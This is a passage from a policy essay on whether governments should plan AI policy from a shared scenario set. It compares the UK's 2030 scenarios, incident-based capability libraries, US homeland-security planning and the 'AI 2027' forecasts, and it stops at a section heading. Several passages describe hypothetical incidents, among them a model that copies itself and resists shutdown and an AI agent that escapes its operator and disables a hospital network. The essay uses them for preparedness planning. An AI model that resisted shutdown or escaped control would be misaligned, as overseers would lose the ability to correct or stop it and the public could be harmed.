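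Plans from different countries are harder to compare because the same AI would affect each economy differently. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 70 per cent of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance. In the United States and other advanced economies the share is around 60 per cent. Two governments could therefore start from the same scenario, make no mistakes and still arrive at different budgets. A common set would give them a useful shared starting point, but to compare their budgets they would also have to publish how they got from the scenario to the figure.

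### Agreeing on action without agreeing on the odds

Two governments that cannot agree on the probability of Take-Off might still agree to prepare for it. Suppose one puts the probability at 10 per cent and the other at 40 per cent. Preparing would cost each government £1 billion and would help only if Take-Off happened. Each should then prepare if its probability estimate multiplied by the loss it would avert is greater than £1 billion.

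| Loss that preparation would avert | Expected saving at 10% | Expected saving at 40% | Who should prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 8 | Both |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | Only the second government |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Neither |

With these probabilities, the two governments reach different conclusions whenever the loss averted is between 2.5 and 10. They can ignore their disagreement about probability when the loss is 20, but when it is 5, what each should do depends on whose probability is used, and sharing a scenario set doesn't change that. The claim is therefore right about cheap precautions against enormous losses and about measures that are plainly not worth the money. It is wrong about the expensive measures in between, which are probably the ones governments argue about most.

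A common set can still help two governments argue more productively. If both accept the same description of Take-Off, they can compare their estimates of the damage. They may find that they agree about the damage and differ only about the odds, or the reverse.

They could also agree to act later, if they see a signpost such as a leading company announcing that AI now does nearly all of its research. Assume both governments think the chance of seeing this is 60 per cent if Take-Off is coming and 20 per cent if it isn't. On seeing the signpost, the first government should raise its probability of Take-Off from 10 to 25 per cent (0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.18)). Averting a loss of 5 is then worth 1.25, which is more than the cost, so both governments should prepare.

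This is probably the best argument that governments can agree without settling the odds, but it depends on having enough time. If late preparation averts only half the loss, it is worth about 0.6 to the first government, which should still refuse to pay. Signposts are hard to use in Take-Off because progress is very fast and the warning signs look like isolated incidents that engineers appear to have fixed.

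Some evidence suggests that experts will work on scenarios together even when they disagree about how likely those scenarios are. The OECD (2024) summarised a June meeting of its expert group on AI futures, whose members disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence was plausible or even a coherent concept. Several nevertheless wanted a dedicated programme of work on scenarios for it, while others thought the subject already received too much attention. One member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities advance dramatically and everything else stays the same. The experts could work together without first agreeing on probabilities, but their disagreement carried over into the choice of which futures to study.

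The OECD planned a separate forecasting exercise to collect probabilities and compare the group's estimates with those of people with a strong forecasting record. Governments that share a scenario set could do something similar and exchange their probabilities along with the set. They would then know which of their preparations depended on those probabilities.

### Whether a common set is politically cheap

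A scenario set without probabilities does avoid one kind of political fight, because officials have no percentages to bargain down. Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests can dilute scientific findings when governments help to draft them, particularly findings on the likelihood of future scenarios. They note that critics have accused the UN's climate panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

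Governments can still disagree about the subject and tone of a common set. When experts drafted the interim version of the International AI Safety Report in 2024, the Irish representative published a short dissent that called the report's general tone "excessively negative". Pouget and colleagues expect countries that want to build up their AI industries, including China and France, to resist a narrow focus on the dangers of advanced AI. Britain and the United States might object if others widened the scope too far. A team writing a common scenario set would face the same dispute when deciding how many of the futures should be good. GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

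British energy planners have had much longer to find out whether scenarios can stay neutral. The Tyndall Centre's *Lessons from two decades of energy scenario development* (2026), which draws on a workshop about British practice, includes "the politics that scenarios cannot escape" among its themes. This theme covers the politics of growth and the choice of technologies.

Governments would also have to accept how the writers portray them. In Take-Off, for example, the Americans in charge of the leading system dismiss concerns about its safety. An American department that adopted the British set would have to treat this as plausible, though not necessarily likely, and a newspaper could report that Washington was planning to lose control of its own AI. GO-Science seems aware that foreigners may read the scenarios differently. The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios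 to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six steps that GO-Science recommends to departments, including discussing whether people elsewhere would prefer a different future.

Adopting a common set is easy mainly for a government that doesn't do much with it. If the government states no probabilities, budgets or commitments, its allies learn very little about what it will do. They learn more if it publishes the results of its stress tests, but then it has to admit which of its policies fail.

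### Who uses the British set

The British government is the natural place to look for the benefits of a common baseline, because its first scenario set has been public since April 2025. GO-Science, which published the set, reports that departments across government have used it to stress test policies and that it is in regular demand, but doesn't name the departments or say which policies they changed. So far, this report is the only evidence that the scenarios are widely used. Attendance at the workshops for the 2026 set doesn't show use, since officials can help to write scenarios without ever planning from them.

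GO-Science's claim may well be true, since it runs briefings and workshops on the scenarios and is in a good position to know. But departments have little reason to publish stress tests that embarrass them. An outsider can't check whether a department reconsidered a large programme or held a single afternoon's discussion, which would be very different kinds of success.

Government documents on related subjects offer little help. The UK government's January 2026 assessment of AI and the labour market doesn't mention the scenarios, although the first set had come out nine months earlier. This is only weak evidence that officials ignored them, because the assessment reviews existing research and doesn't test policies. It proposes indicators to monitor, including the length of tasks AI agents can complete, the number of businesses using AI and changes in job adverts for occupations exposed to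 AI. These would make good signposts for a common scenario set if there were agreement on which readings pointed to which scenario.

British officials can also work from several other government descriptions of AI's future. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, which the government uses to prepare for emergencies, would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit to this in his reply (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He pointed to the register's existing treatment of AI as a chronic risk, to a separate analysis of chronic risks and to DSIT's own AI risk register. James Ancell, the Cabinet Office's head of foresight, has set out other scenarios about how AI may change the work of government analysts (Ancell, in *How AI will reshape government analysis*).

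Some of this variety is reasonable. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* tells officials that existing scenarios are a good starting point but often answer a specific question, so a team may need to do further work. It also says that the discussion behind a scenario is often as important as the finished product.

A risk register also has a different purpose from a set of scenarios, so the government can sensibly keep both. But an emergency planner who reads that AI might escape human control still has to work out how that risk differs between Slow Burn and Take-Off, and who would be responsible for responding in each.

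## The view that governments should share incidents and duties, not future worlds

Some researchers think that planners should start with an incident rather than a future world. Two departments can agree that Take-Off is a serious possibility and still not know what either would do about it. Working through an incident gives them duties they can explain to each other, such as who will watch for the problem and who will take charge. They may also find that neither has the legal power to switch the system off.

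*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses three such accounts to look for gaps in the US federal government's defences. In one of them, an AI company lets a new model automate much of its research, and the model becomes able to copy itself and resist shutdown. Some employees are alarmed but don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. One cheap remedy is a hotline staffed by people who understand AI. Wasil and colleagues also want the government to decide which agency is responsible for what in an AI emergency, and to hold regular drills. A reader of Take-Off might worry about the same danger without noticing that employees have no clear way to report it to the government.

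### From incidents to government capabilities

Three hand-picked incidents can't cover much, so Mengesha and colleagues designed a method for building a larger library and turning it into a list of priorities. They start with four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class they choose three questions with two possible answers, which gives eight combinations. In the cyber class, the questions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the technology, and whether the AI acts alone or needs a person's approval. They then look for a published scenario that fits each combination and take the most severe if several fit. Four classes should produce 32 scenarios, but the paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations presumably stayed empty.

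The team then lists what a government might need to be able to do. Each of the 65 capabilities pairs an action with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make up the ability to cut off access to a model that people are already using. Raters take one capability and one scenario at a time and answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
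- Would the response fail without it?

They also score, from 1 to 3, how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would do.

Suppose an AI agent escapes its operator's control and disables a hospital network. The government could order the company behind the agent to cut off the model. This might end the attack (3 for help), but clinics and businesses that rely on the same model would lose it (2 for harm). The government could also bring the relevant agencies together under one lead, which would help somewhat (2 for help) and take only staff time (1 for harm). Assume the response needs both and the damage is national, the lowest of the three levels of severity. Mengesha and colleagues offer several decision rules for judging these two capabilities.

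| Decision rule | What it requires | Cut off the model | Mobilise the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No-regret** | Some help without severe harm | Passes | Passes |
| **Decisive-only** | A major effect on the crisis without severe harm | Passes | Fails |
| **Do-no-harm** | Some help at operational cost only | Fails | Passes |
| **Load-bearing** | Some help and no substitute | Passes | Passes |
| **Worst-case** | The same, in existential scenarios only | Fails | Fails |

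A government chooses the rule that suits its attitude to risk and ranks the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one passes.

### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two members rated each one. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could begin preparing before it has decided how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off deployment came first with 32 per cent. In a library of 28 scenarios, those figures would be one and nine.

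The agreement between the other rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all apply the same basic test, that a capability should help at least somewhat. Only the decisive-only rule sets a higher bar, and the ranking changed under it. The pilot therefore gives a government some reason to improve coordination whatever its attitude to risk, but a government deciding whether to legislate for the power to shut down a model still has to choose a rule.

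The raters judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities generally need preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had built 11 could still fail. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting by naming a lead institution for each class of crisis before it happens, which takes few resources.

Since every incident fits at least two of the UK's five worlds, officials can't dismiss any of them as belonging to a future the government doesn't consider plausible. But the library fits some worlds better than others. The team gave each incident a full mark if it could happen as written in a given world and half a mark if only a weaker version could. Only about 14 per cent of the library fits Slow Burn, and most of the incidents imply a world closer to Take-Off. A government that planned from the library alone would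 mainly prepare for rapid progress, perhaps without realising it.

### The American precedent

The US government has already tried planning from incidents on a national scale. In December 2003 President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set a goal for national preparedness that covered terrorism, natural disasters and accidents. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote the 15 National Planning Scenarios for this purpose. *The National Preparedness System* (Bea, 2005) lists them with their projected losses. Twelve involve terrorist attacks, such as detonating a nuclear device in a large city, spraying nerve gas into the ventilation of office buildings and infecting livestock with foot-and-mouth disease. The other three are an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

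*Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how DHS turned these stories into a list of capabilities. Officials wrote down the tasks that each scenario would require and removed the duplicates, which left about 1,600. Working with state and local responders, they picked out about 300 critical tasks and grouped these into 36 capabilities, the Target Capabilities List. One task in the influenza scenario, for instance, is providing immunisations, which is part of "mass prophylaxis", the ability to get preventive treatment to everyone affected in time. DHS's *National Preparedness Guidelines* (2007) expanded the list to 37 capabilities and described the scenarios as a source of "common assumptions" for planning nationwide. McLean now hopes the British worlds will serve a similar purpose.

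The council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because it thought responders already knew how to handle them. It also didn't rank the scenarios by risk. Some state and local officials told GAO they doubted that a set with so many terrorist attacks was a suitable basis for planning. Yet GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities were useful in all kinds of disaster, and DHS agreed. Search and rescue, for example, is needed after both bombs and earthquakes.

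The emphasis on terrorism may have done more damage through the grant rules. Bea reports that exercises funded by certain DHS programmes in 2005 had to use terrorism scenarios. From 2006, states would also have to comply with the new preparedness system to qualify for federal preparedness money. Congress had appropriated about $3.6 billion for this in 2005. These rules gave even a town on a flood plain a financial reason to rehearse for a terrorist attack, such as one using nerve gas.

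DHS restricted access to the scenarios by keeping the planning tools on a password-protected website, although shortened versions circulated more widely. In March 2005 the Associated Press, in *Security Report Outlines Terror Scenarios* (2005), reported that several states had accidentally posted a confidential draft online, but a DHS review found that only Hawaii had done so. The Star-Bulletin's *Terror contingency plans yanked off state Web site* (2005) explains that Hawaii's civil defence department had posted the draft in November so that firefighters, police and medical workers could comment. It stayed online for more than three months. Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, called the posting a mistake, while state officials replied that the document was not marked confidential. Both had a point, because the draft described ways to kill thousands of people, but the responders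 it was meant for could hardly prepare without reading it.

The scenarios did much less to settle who would do what. One described a category 5 hurricane striking a major city, with a thousand deaths and a million people evacuated. Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans in August 2005, and GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009) names unclear roles and responsibilities as one cause of the disjointed response. Katrina alone is a harsh test of the scenarios, since DHS had published its interim goal only five months earlier. But by April 2009 officials still hadn't completed 49 of the 72 plans meant to spell out these roles.

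Exercises had similar problems. In February 2008, senior officials rehearsed their response to an influenza pandemic. The report on the exercise recommended that an interagency group work on communications but didn't name a responsible department or official. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later found someone to take charge of nearly all such fixes, but it had no authority to make other federal agencies carry them out. In the six states that GAO visited, only 15 of 44 exercise reports included a plan for correcting the problems they found. An incident scenario can prompt officials to ask who is in charge, but someone with enough authority still has to assign the responsibility.

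### What replaced the 15 scenarios

In March 2011 President Barack Obama replaced Bush's directive with one that relied much less on scenarios. Donald Lumpkins, who ran the programme at FEMA, explained why in a public briefing, *Presidential Policy Directive 8 (PPD-8) and the National Preparedness System* (Lumpkins, 2012). He said that people, including those at FEMA, had treated the scenarios as "one size fits all", although Baltimore, Maryland and the nation might each have different worries. The Target Capabilities List also left out mitigation, which means reducing the damage from a disaster in advance, for example by moving houses off a flood plain.

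The new system used a national risk assessment and a new list of core capabilities that included mitigation. In October 2011, the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* raised doubts about this approach because the full results of the risk assessment were classified and the published findings seemed too broad to help officials choose capabilities. The Heritage Foundation's *Two Steps Backward* objected that the administration was wasting resources by starting again instead of building on the earlier work.

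The US government thus dropped its fixed set of scenarios but kept capability-based planning. Mengesha and colleagues want to keep both and revise the scenarios whenever agreed signposts appear. They point out that the American scenarios kept shaping the capability list long after the threats had changed.

Governments that share AI incidents could run into Lumpkins's problem on a larger scale, because their powers differ even more than those of Baltimore and Maryland. A government can cut off an AI system's computing power much more easily if the data centres are on its own territory. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that countries compare what each of them could do against the same list of required capabilities. A small country might discover that its entire plan for a runaway model is to call the US government, and it would help both governments to know this.

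### If-then commitments

Governments can also agree on duties without writing scenarios, by making if-then commitments. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular action once a particular condition is met, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. Unlike a signpost, it also specifies who will act and how. Several leading AI companies have made such commitments about their own models. A company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until its safeguards have withstood outside testing.

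Mengesha and colleagues note that the idea was originally meant for countries as well as companies. Two governments could promise that if an AI agent operating from one country disables a hospital in the other, a named agency will report what it knows within six hours. They could make this promise even if they disagreed completely about what AI will be like in 2030.

It is hard to make sure that anyone keeps the promise. AI companies set different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Competition also weakens the commitments. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the version of Anthropic's safety policy adopted in February 2026 makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify. A company's promise also doesn't oblige a government to do anything. California has required developers to report serious incidents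 since January 2026, but a report is of little use if the official who receives it can't trace the system or stop it. Mengesha and colleagues intend their capability list to cover the government's part of the arrangement.

### What an incident library misses

People who prefer future worlds can reply that incident scenarios leave out slow changes. Suppose firms gradually stop hiring junior office workers and office employment falls by 3 per cent a year. There is no single day when a government would need a crisis meeting, but after eight years more than a fifth of the jobs have gone. A finance ministry can use the UK's Transformation Economy scenario to plan for such a change.

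Mengesha and colleagues would probably miss it, because they preferred scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms. They do include concentration of power, but in one scenario of that class, "Winning the AGI Race", raters found none of the 13 capabilities indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that the library of capabilities may have a gap, or that the scenario may not be a problem for emergency response. The Congressional Research Service took a similar view of natural hazards in 2011, when it expected the new preparedness policies to leave slow-onset hazards to land-use, environmental and economic policy.

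A government could respond to a slow change with an if-then commitment, such as extending unemployment benefits once graduate unemployment passes 10 per cent. This works reasonably well for relief, which can start fairly late and still do good. It is less promising for concentration of power, since an organisation that already controls the important systems may be able to ignore the commitment. It is also hard to choose a good threshold without some idea of where the trend is heading.

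The wider state of the world also affects which duties make sense. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, so the authorities could cut off a dangerous model by contacting the right company, although the US government would find this easier than the British government. In Open Frontier, people can run nearly equivalent models on their own machines, so there may be no company to contact. Officials need both the incident and the world to check whether the same response would work in each British world. Mengesha and colleagues didn't check this, but they accept that exploring possible futures may be a necessary step before examining failures in detail.

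Another objection is that incident lists prepare governments for the last crisis. But scenarios can do the same. *Strengthening National Preparedness*, a DHS fact sheet from April 2005, said that the country "must prepare for the next major event, not the last one". The scenarios it introduced were mostly terrorist attacks, three and a half years after 11 September 2001, and the next major event was Hurricane Katrina.

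### The influenza test

British planning before COVID-19 is a good test of these objections. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so officials had expected roughly the right kind of emergency. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, planners didn't anticipate asymptomatic transmission, and the response was ineffective as a result. People could spread COVID-19 without feeling ill, which made it much harder to contain by finding and isolating those with symptoms.

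This counts against planning around one incident, but it doesn't show that planning around future worlds would have worked better. A set of worlds for 2020 might have included a severe pandemic, but there would have been little reason to specify when patients became infectious. Planning around SARS, the coronavirus that spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, wouldn't have solved the problem either, because people with SARS mostly infected others after they had become ill.

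Planners would have done better to consider several pandemics that differed in important ways. A team using the method of Mengesha and colleagues might have asked whether the disease spreads before symptoms appear, whether existing drugs work against it and whether it mainly threatens the old or the young. At least one of the eight resulting scenarios would have looked a lot like COVID-19. A later review of the UK's risk assessment recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. But the method would have worked only if someone had thought to ask about spread before symptoms, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of questions limits what their library can reveal.

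The American influenza scenario was wrong in a different way. It projected 87,000 deaths, which Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, criticised as unrealistically low. COVID-19 went on to kill more than a million Americans. The capabilities that DHS had listed by 2007 look better in hindsight. They included laboratory testing, isolation and quarantine, and mass prophylaxis, all of which mattered in 2020 even though the virus was different.

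## The view that several competing sets are safer than one

British pandemic planners didn't ask whether people could spread a disease before they felt ill. If every department plans from one scenario set, an omission like that affects all their plans. With several competing sets, another team might have asked the question.

Suppose each of three scenario sets has a 30 per cent chance of leaving out the future that arrives. If the three teams work independently, the chance that all of them leave it out is under 3 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they share the same assumptions, the chance could still be close to 30 per cent. Competing sets therefore protect a government only to the extent that the teams' assumptions differ.

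### What drops out of a set

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has published an unusually full account of how it chose its scenarios. It sorts the finished scenarios by two variables but built them from nine factors, chosen from a list of 25. Each factor had a yes-or-no value, which produces 512 combinations (2⁹). CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It also dropped the possibility of powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more important for policy and needed to keep the set manageable, "not because it is unlikely".

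That makes sense for a team looking for dangers. But a government deciding whether to restrict open-weight models also needs a scenario in which the restriction would be a mistake, and the British set doesn't clearly include one either. Open Frontier scores 5 for access but only 2 for security, and no other scenario scores above 3 for access. An official who tested the restriction against both sets could easily conclude that the restriction was robust.

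Stories about AI can narrow a government's options even when nobody calls them scenarios. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifesto-like texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen promises abundance if governments stay out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants marginalised communities to help shape technology and to be free to refuse harmful systems, even ones that work. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories make the future look settled and leave few policy options. People who fear extinction push for centralised control, enthusiasts reject regulation, and some critics of present harms see reform as futile. The study uses one text per group and doesn't trace any text's influence on a government, so it shows how stories could limit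 what governments consider but not that they have.

Refusal of AI is also hard to find in the British set. GO-Science expects widespread use of AI in 2030 even at the lowest adoption score. The Slow Burn scenario comes closest to refusal, because public opposition deters some uses in health, education and criminal justice.

Users can narrow a set further. GO-Science gives one detailed example of a department adapting its framework. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That assumption was reasonable, but the department also dropped Open Frontier, in which attackers using freely available models generally outpace defenders. A health service that depends on its computer networks should probably test that scenario.

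The best reply to the objection is that open-ended discussion has blind spots too. Each of the manifestos presents a single future, and none came out of a scenario exercise. People in an unstructured meeting rarely write down which futures they failed to discuss, whereas anyone can check CFG's list. Scenario teams can also widen a set on purpose. CFG first assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Outside experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so the team wrote both endings. GO-Science suggests that users add shocks from outside the scenarios, such as universal support for the same AI safety standards.

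It is hard to widen a set that has to stay small, though. When GO-Science added Augmented Growth, a largely good future, in 2026, it merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off. Unpredictable Advanced AI had scored 5 for both capability and access. Take-Off scores 5 for capability but only 2 for access, so the set lost its scenario in which anybody could use the most powerful AI. A second team with its own set could have kept that scenario.

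### Who chooses the questions

The people who choose a set's uncertainties also influence what governments discuss. A labour minister would find more to discuss in the GO-Science set, which gives job losses their own score. CFG considered job losses but left them out of its nine factors because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. A foreign minister would find more in CFG's set, where one factor is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to restrict the development of the most powerful models. The highest cooperation score in the GO-Science set means only shared standards amid continuing rivalry.

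This can matter even if neither team acted selfishly. Governments that had no say in the questions may distrust the answers, and Chinese officials have objected to frameworks written by others.

GO-Science tries to stay neutral by leaving British policy out of its scenarios, while the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, includes policy in its own. The nonprofit's 2025 post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a method called "scenario scrutiny", in which anyone with a proposal tries to write a plausible, detailed story where it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether every government and company in the story is following its own interests.

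A plan to beat China to human-level AI, for example, has to cover what the United States would do after winning. It might sabotage the Chinese projects, license the technology to Beijing or simply enjoy a year of growth while China caught up. If the writer can't say which, the plan is little more than a slogan. A policy can pass this test and still be bad. The AI Futures Project compares the test to asking a builder for blueprints before awarding a contract.

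The group found a flaw in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform human programmers. Then it realised that neither country could reliably check on the other, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story and changed its real policy priorities to match. Officials who test a policy against fixed worlds in 2030 might not notice that work has to start in 2027. For this, GO-Science recommends a separate exercise called backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps it requires.

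The finished story, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. In it, a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under its terms, if the deal breaks down, the parties lose the computing power they have built since signing, possibly through kill switches that their rival controls, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

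Such detail makes a plan easier to attack and correct than a proposal for only "international cooperation" would be. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo regretted that nothing important happens in the story until the United States and China make their deal. He now thinks a deal would be more likely if the United States had already regulated its own companies. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, doubts the economics of the story and therefore the recommendations that depend on it. One reader commented that the story leaves out the possibility of a US government takeover of the AI companies.

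Scenario scrutiny still gives the author a lot of power, because the author decides how everyone else in the story behaves. In *AI 2040*, for example, the US government does what the AI Futures Project recommends. The AI Futures Project also warns that people who write a detailed story may come to think it more likely than it is, and says that a good policy should work in many other plausible worlds. A scenario set that contains no policy is useful for checking whether a proposed policy does.

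Competing sets also reflect their authors' interests, and a ministry may pick the one that suits its budget. Defenders of a common set can reply that a broad group of authors and a public list of omissions offer better protection. Thirteen government bodies took part in the British workshops, so no single department chose the questions. A labour ministry that reads CFG's list of omissions can see why job losses are missing and complain. This reply works reasonably well within one government. It is weaker between governments, because another country's ministry can read the British set but had no part in writing it.

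### How officials received "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project's first scenario, "AI 2027", shows what can happen when officials take up a single story. It came out in April 2025 and runs to about 50 pages, much of it month by month. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research in 2027, and superintelligence soon follows. The authors wrote what they thought most likely at each point. But co-author Eli Lifland explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that this applied to the main points, and that they also filled in many details, such as the AI's eventual goals, that they knew were unlikely to be exactly right.

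US Vice President JD Vance read the AI 2027 scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). He mentioned it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Vance didn't dismiss the idea of a pause but worried about what China would do in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, mainly fears that people will lose control of AI. Readers have argued ever since about whether the story made the White House more cautious or more competitive, and the interview gives some support to both sides.

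In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario and gave a date of around 2030. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, complained that the United States had built its national policy around a fantasy. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, felt misled. Marcus's evidence for the claim about national policy is mainly that Washington's talking points resembled the scenario's, which is too weak to support it. But Krishnan's reaction suggests that at least one official had taken the year in the scenario's title almost as a promise.

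The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects newspaper reports that the project had been confident of 2027, and lists its authors' forecasts year by year. In April, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project brought its forecasts forward again by about a year and a half because AI had improved at programming faster than expected. The table shows when each author thought there was an even chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

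| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| **April 2025** | 2028 | 2031 |
| **January 2026** | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| **April 2026** | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

By the summer, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been accurate, but the section on mid-2026 was inaccurate because China apparently hadn't merged its AI projects.

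That is a good record for such a specific forecast, and the authors have been open about their errors. "AI 2027" would still have been an awkward baseline for a government. Officials who planned only from it would have relaxed in the winter and hurried again in the spring. If they had used both slow and fast scenarios, they would have had less reason to do either.

### Testing the British set against autumn 2026

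The range of futures in a scenario set can also become dated. GO-Science tried to make its 2026 set last by describing outcomes in 2030 instead of following individual models. At the lowest capability level, which Slow Burn and Open Frontier share, AI in 2030 "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs", but it outperforms experts in fields such as software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. Mathematics first appears among the examples at the middle level.

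Five months after publication, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *AI #196*, an issue of the weekly newsletter thezvi, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. It is the most famous of a series of AI proofs since September, some of them from Google.

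Whether this contradicts the British wording depends on what "autonomously" means. Because Alpöge took part, one could say that AI only supported the breakthrough, which the lowest level allows. That defence seems weak, since GO-Science doesn't say how much human help would disqualify a result. It also describes AI at this level as limited at producing novel insights, and AI in 2026 has already gone beyond that in mathematics.

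A better defence is that mathematics is unusual, because a computer can check the answer. GO-Science warns that progress in mathematics and coding may not carry over easily to tasks such as designing experiments. A minister can also learn little from the proof about how quickly hospitals will adopt AI or whether accountants will keep their jobs. The line is out of date for mathematics, but most of what Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe for jobs, adoption and security could still happen. GO-Science could fix the line by adding a short exception.

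Officials should still be wary of the list of fields. *AI #197*, the December issue of the newsletter thezvi, warns that anyone who claims AI will only do a fixed list of things starts from a bad premise. The issue appeared as US agencies and large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new encryption after recent advances in cryptography.

### Keeping a set up to date

Competing sets also go out of date, so ageing is a weaker argument for them than it first appears, and five neglected sets would be worse than one maintained set. CFG stopped systematically adding new developments in April 2025, three months before publication, and admits that even a month or two can change the outlook substantially.

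Fixed review dates would help if teams can keep to them. The AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was late because the team was finishing *AI 2040*. A government team that has to consult thirteen bodies probably can't expect to manage more than one full review a year, with small corrections in between. A moving end date would also help. A set that ends in 2030 will cover little of the future by mid-2029, whereas *Preparing for the Age of AI* covers the next 36 months, so the appliedAI Institute has to revise it to keep it current.

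Version numbers take little effort to add and would prevent people from confusing one set with another. The first British set is titled *AI 2030 Scenarios* and the second *AI Scenarios 2030*, so a department that says it tested a policy against "the AI 2030 scenarios" could mean either. Old scenarios can also stay in use long after they stop being plausible, as happened with a high-emissions climate scenario that researchers treated as the expected future.

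Signposts can show that a review is needed before the scheduled date. GO-Science tells users to work out what to monitor, but if each department does this separately, one may abandon Slow Burn while another is still budgeting for it. A common signpost could have been "AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics", with the acceptable amount of human help settled in advance. November's proof would then have led either to an immediate review or to a clear reason for not holding one.

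### Comparing notes

The AI Scenarios Network is a looser arrangement than a common set. Convergence Analysis founded it as an informal study group, where CFG's team regularly met with researchers from other civil society organisations to share ideas and criticise each other's scenarios. Groups can take part and still publish different sets.

The AI Futures Project has also encouraged rivals to its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In a collection of responses, it welcomes a reader's alternative, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, as just what it had hoped for.

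These exchanges probably improve the scenarios, but they also make them less independent. The experts CFG consulted included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", as well as Cass-Beggs and da Mota from the Ottawa set and Hobbs and Docherty from the OECD set. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, advised both CFG and GO-Science. The chance that every set misses the same future is therefore probably well above the 3 per cent for fully independent teams. But CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations to avoid commercial influence, while GO-Science consulted experts from Google DeepMind and IBM. Neither team's list of experts includes anyone from the Distributed AI Research Institute.

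A government could get more from such a network by asking it to look for futures that none of the sets contains. A future in which capable open-weight models do little harm would be a good first candidate. The government could then pay a team that does not usually write these scenarios to write the missing one, and departments could test their policies against it while keeping their existing sets.

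## What common scenarios have done in climate policy and banking supervision

Climate researchers have worked from common scenario sets since the 1990s, and bank supervisors in many countries now do the same. Their experience is the closest thing to a trial of a shared scenario set for AI. In both fields, common scenarios have coordinated research and, to a lesser extent, reporting, but there is much less evidence that they have coordinated policy.

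### Four generations of climate scenarios

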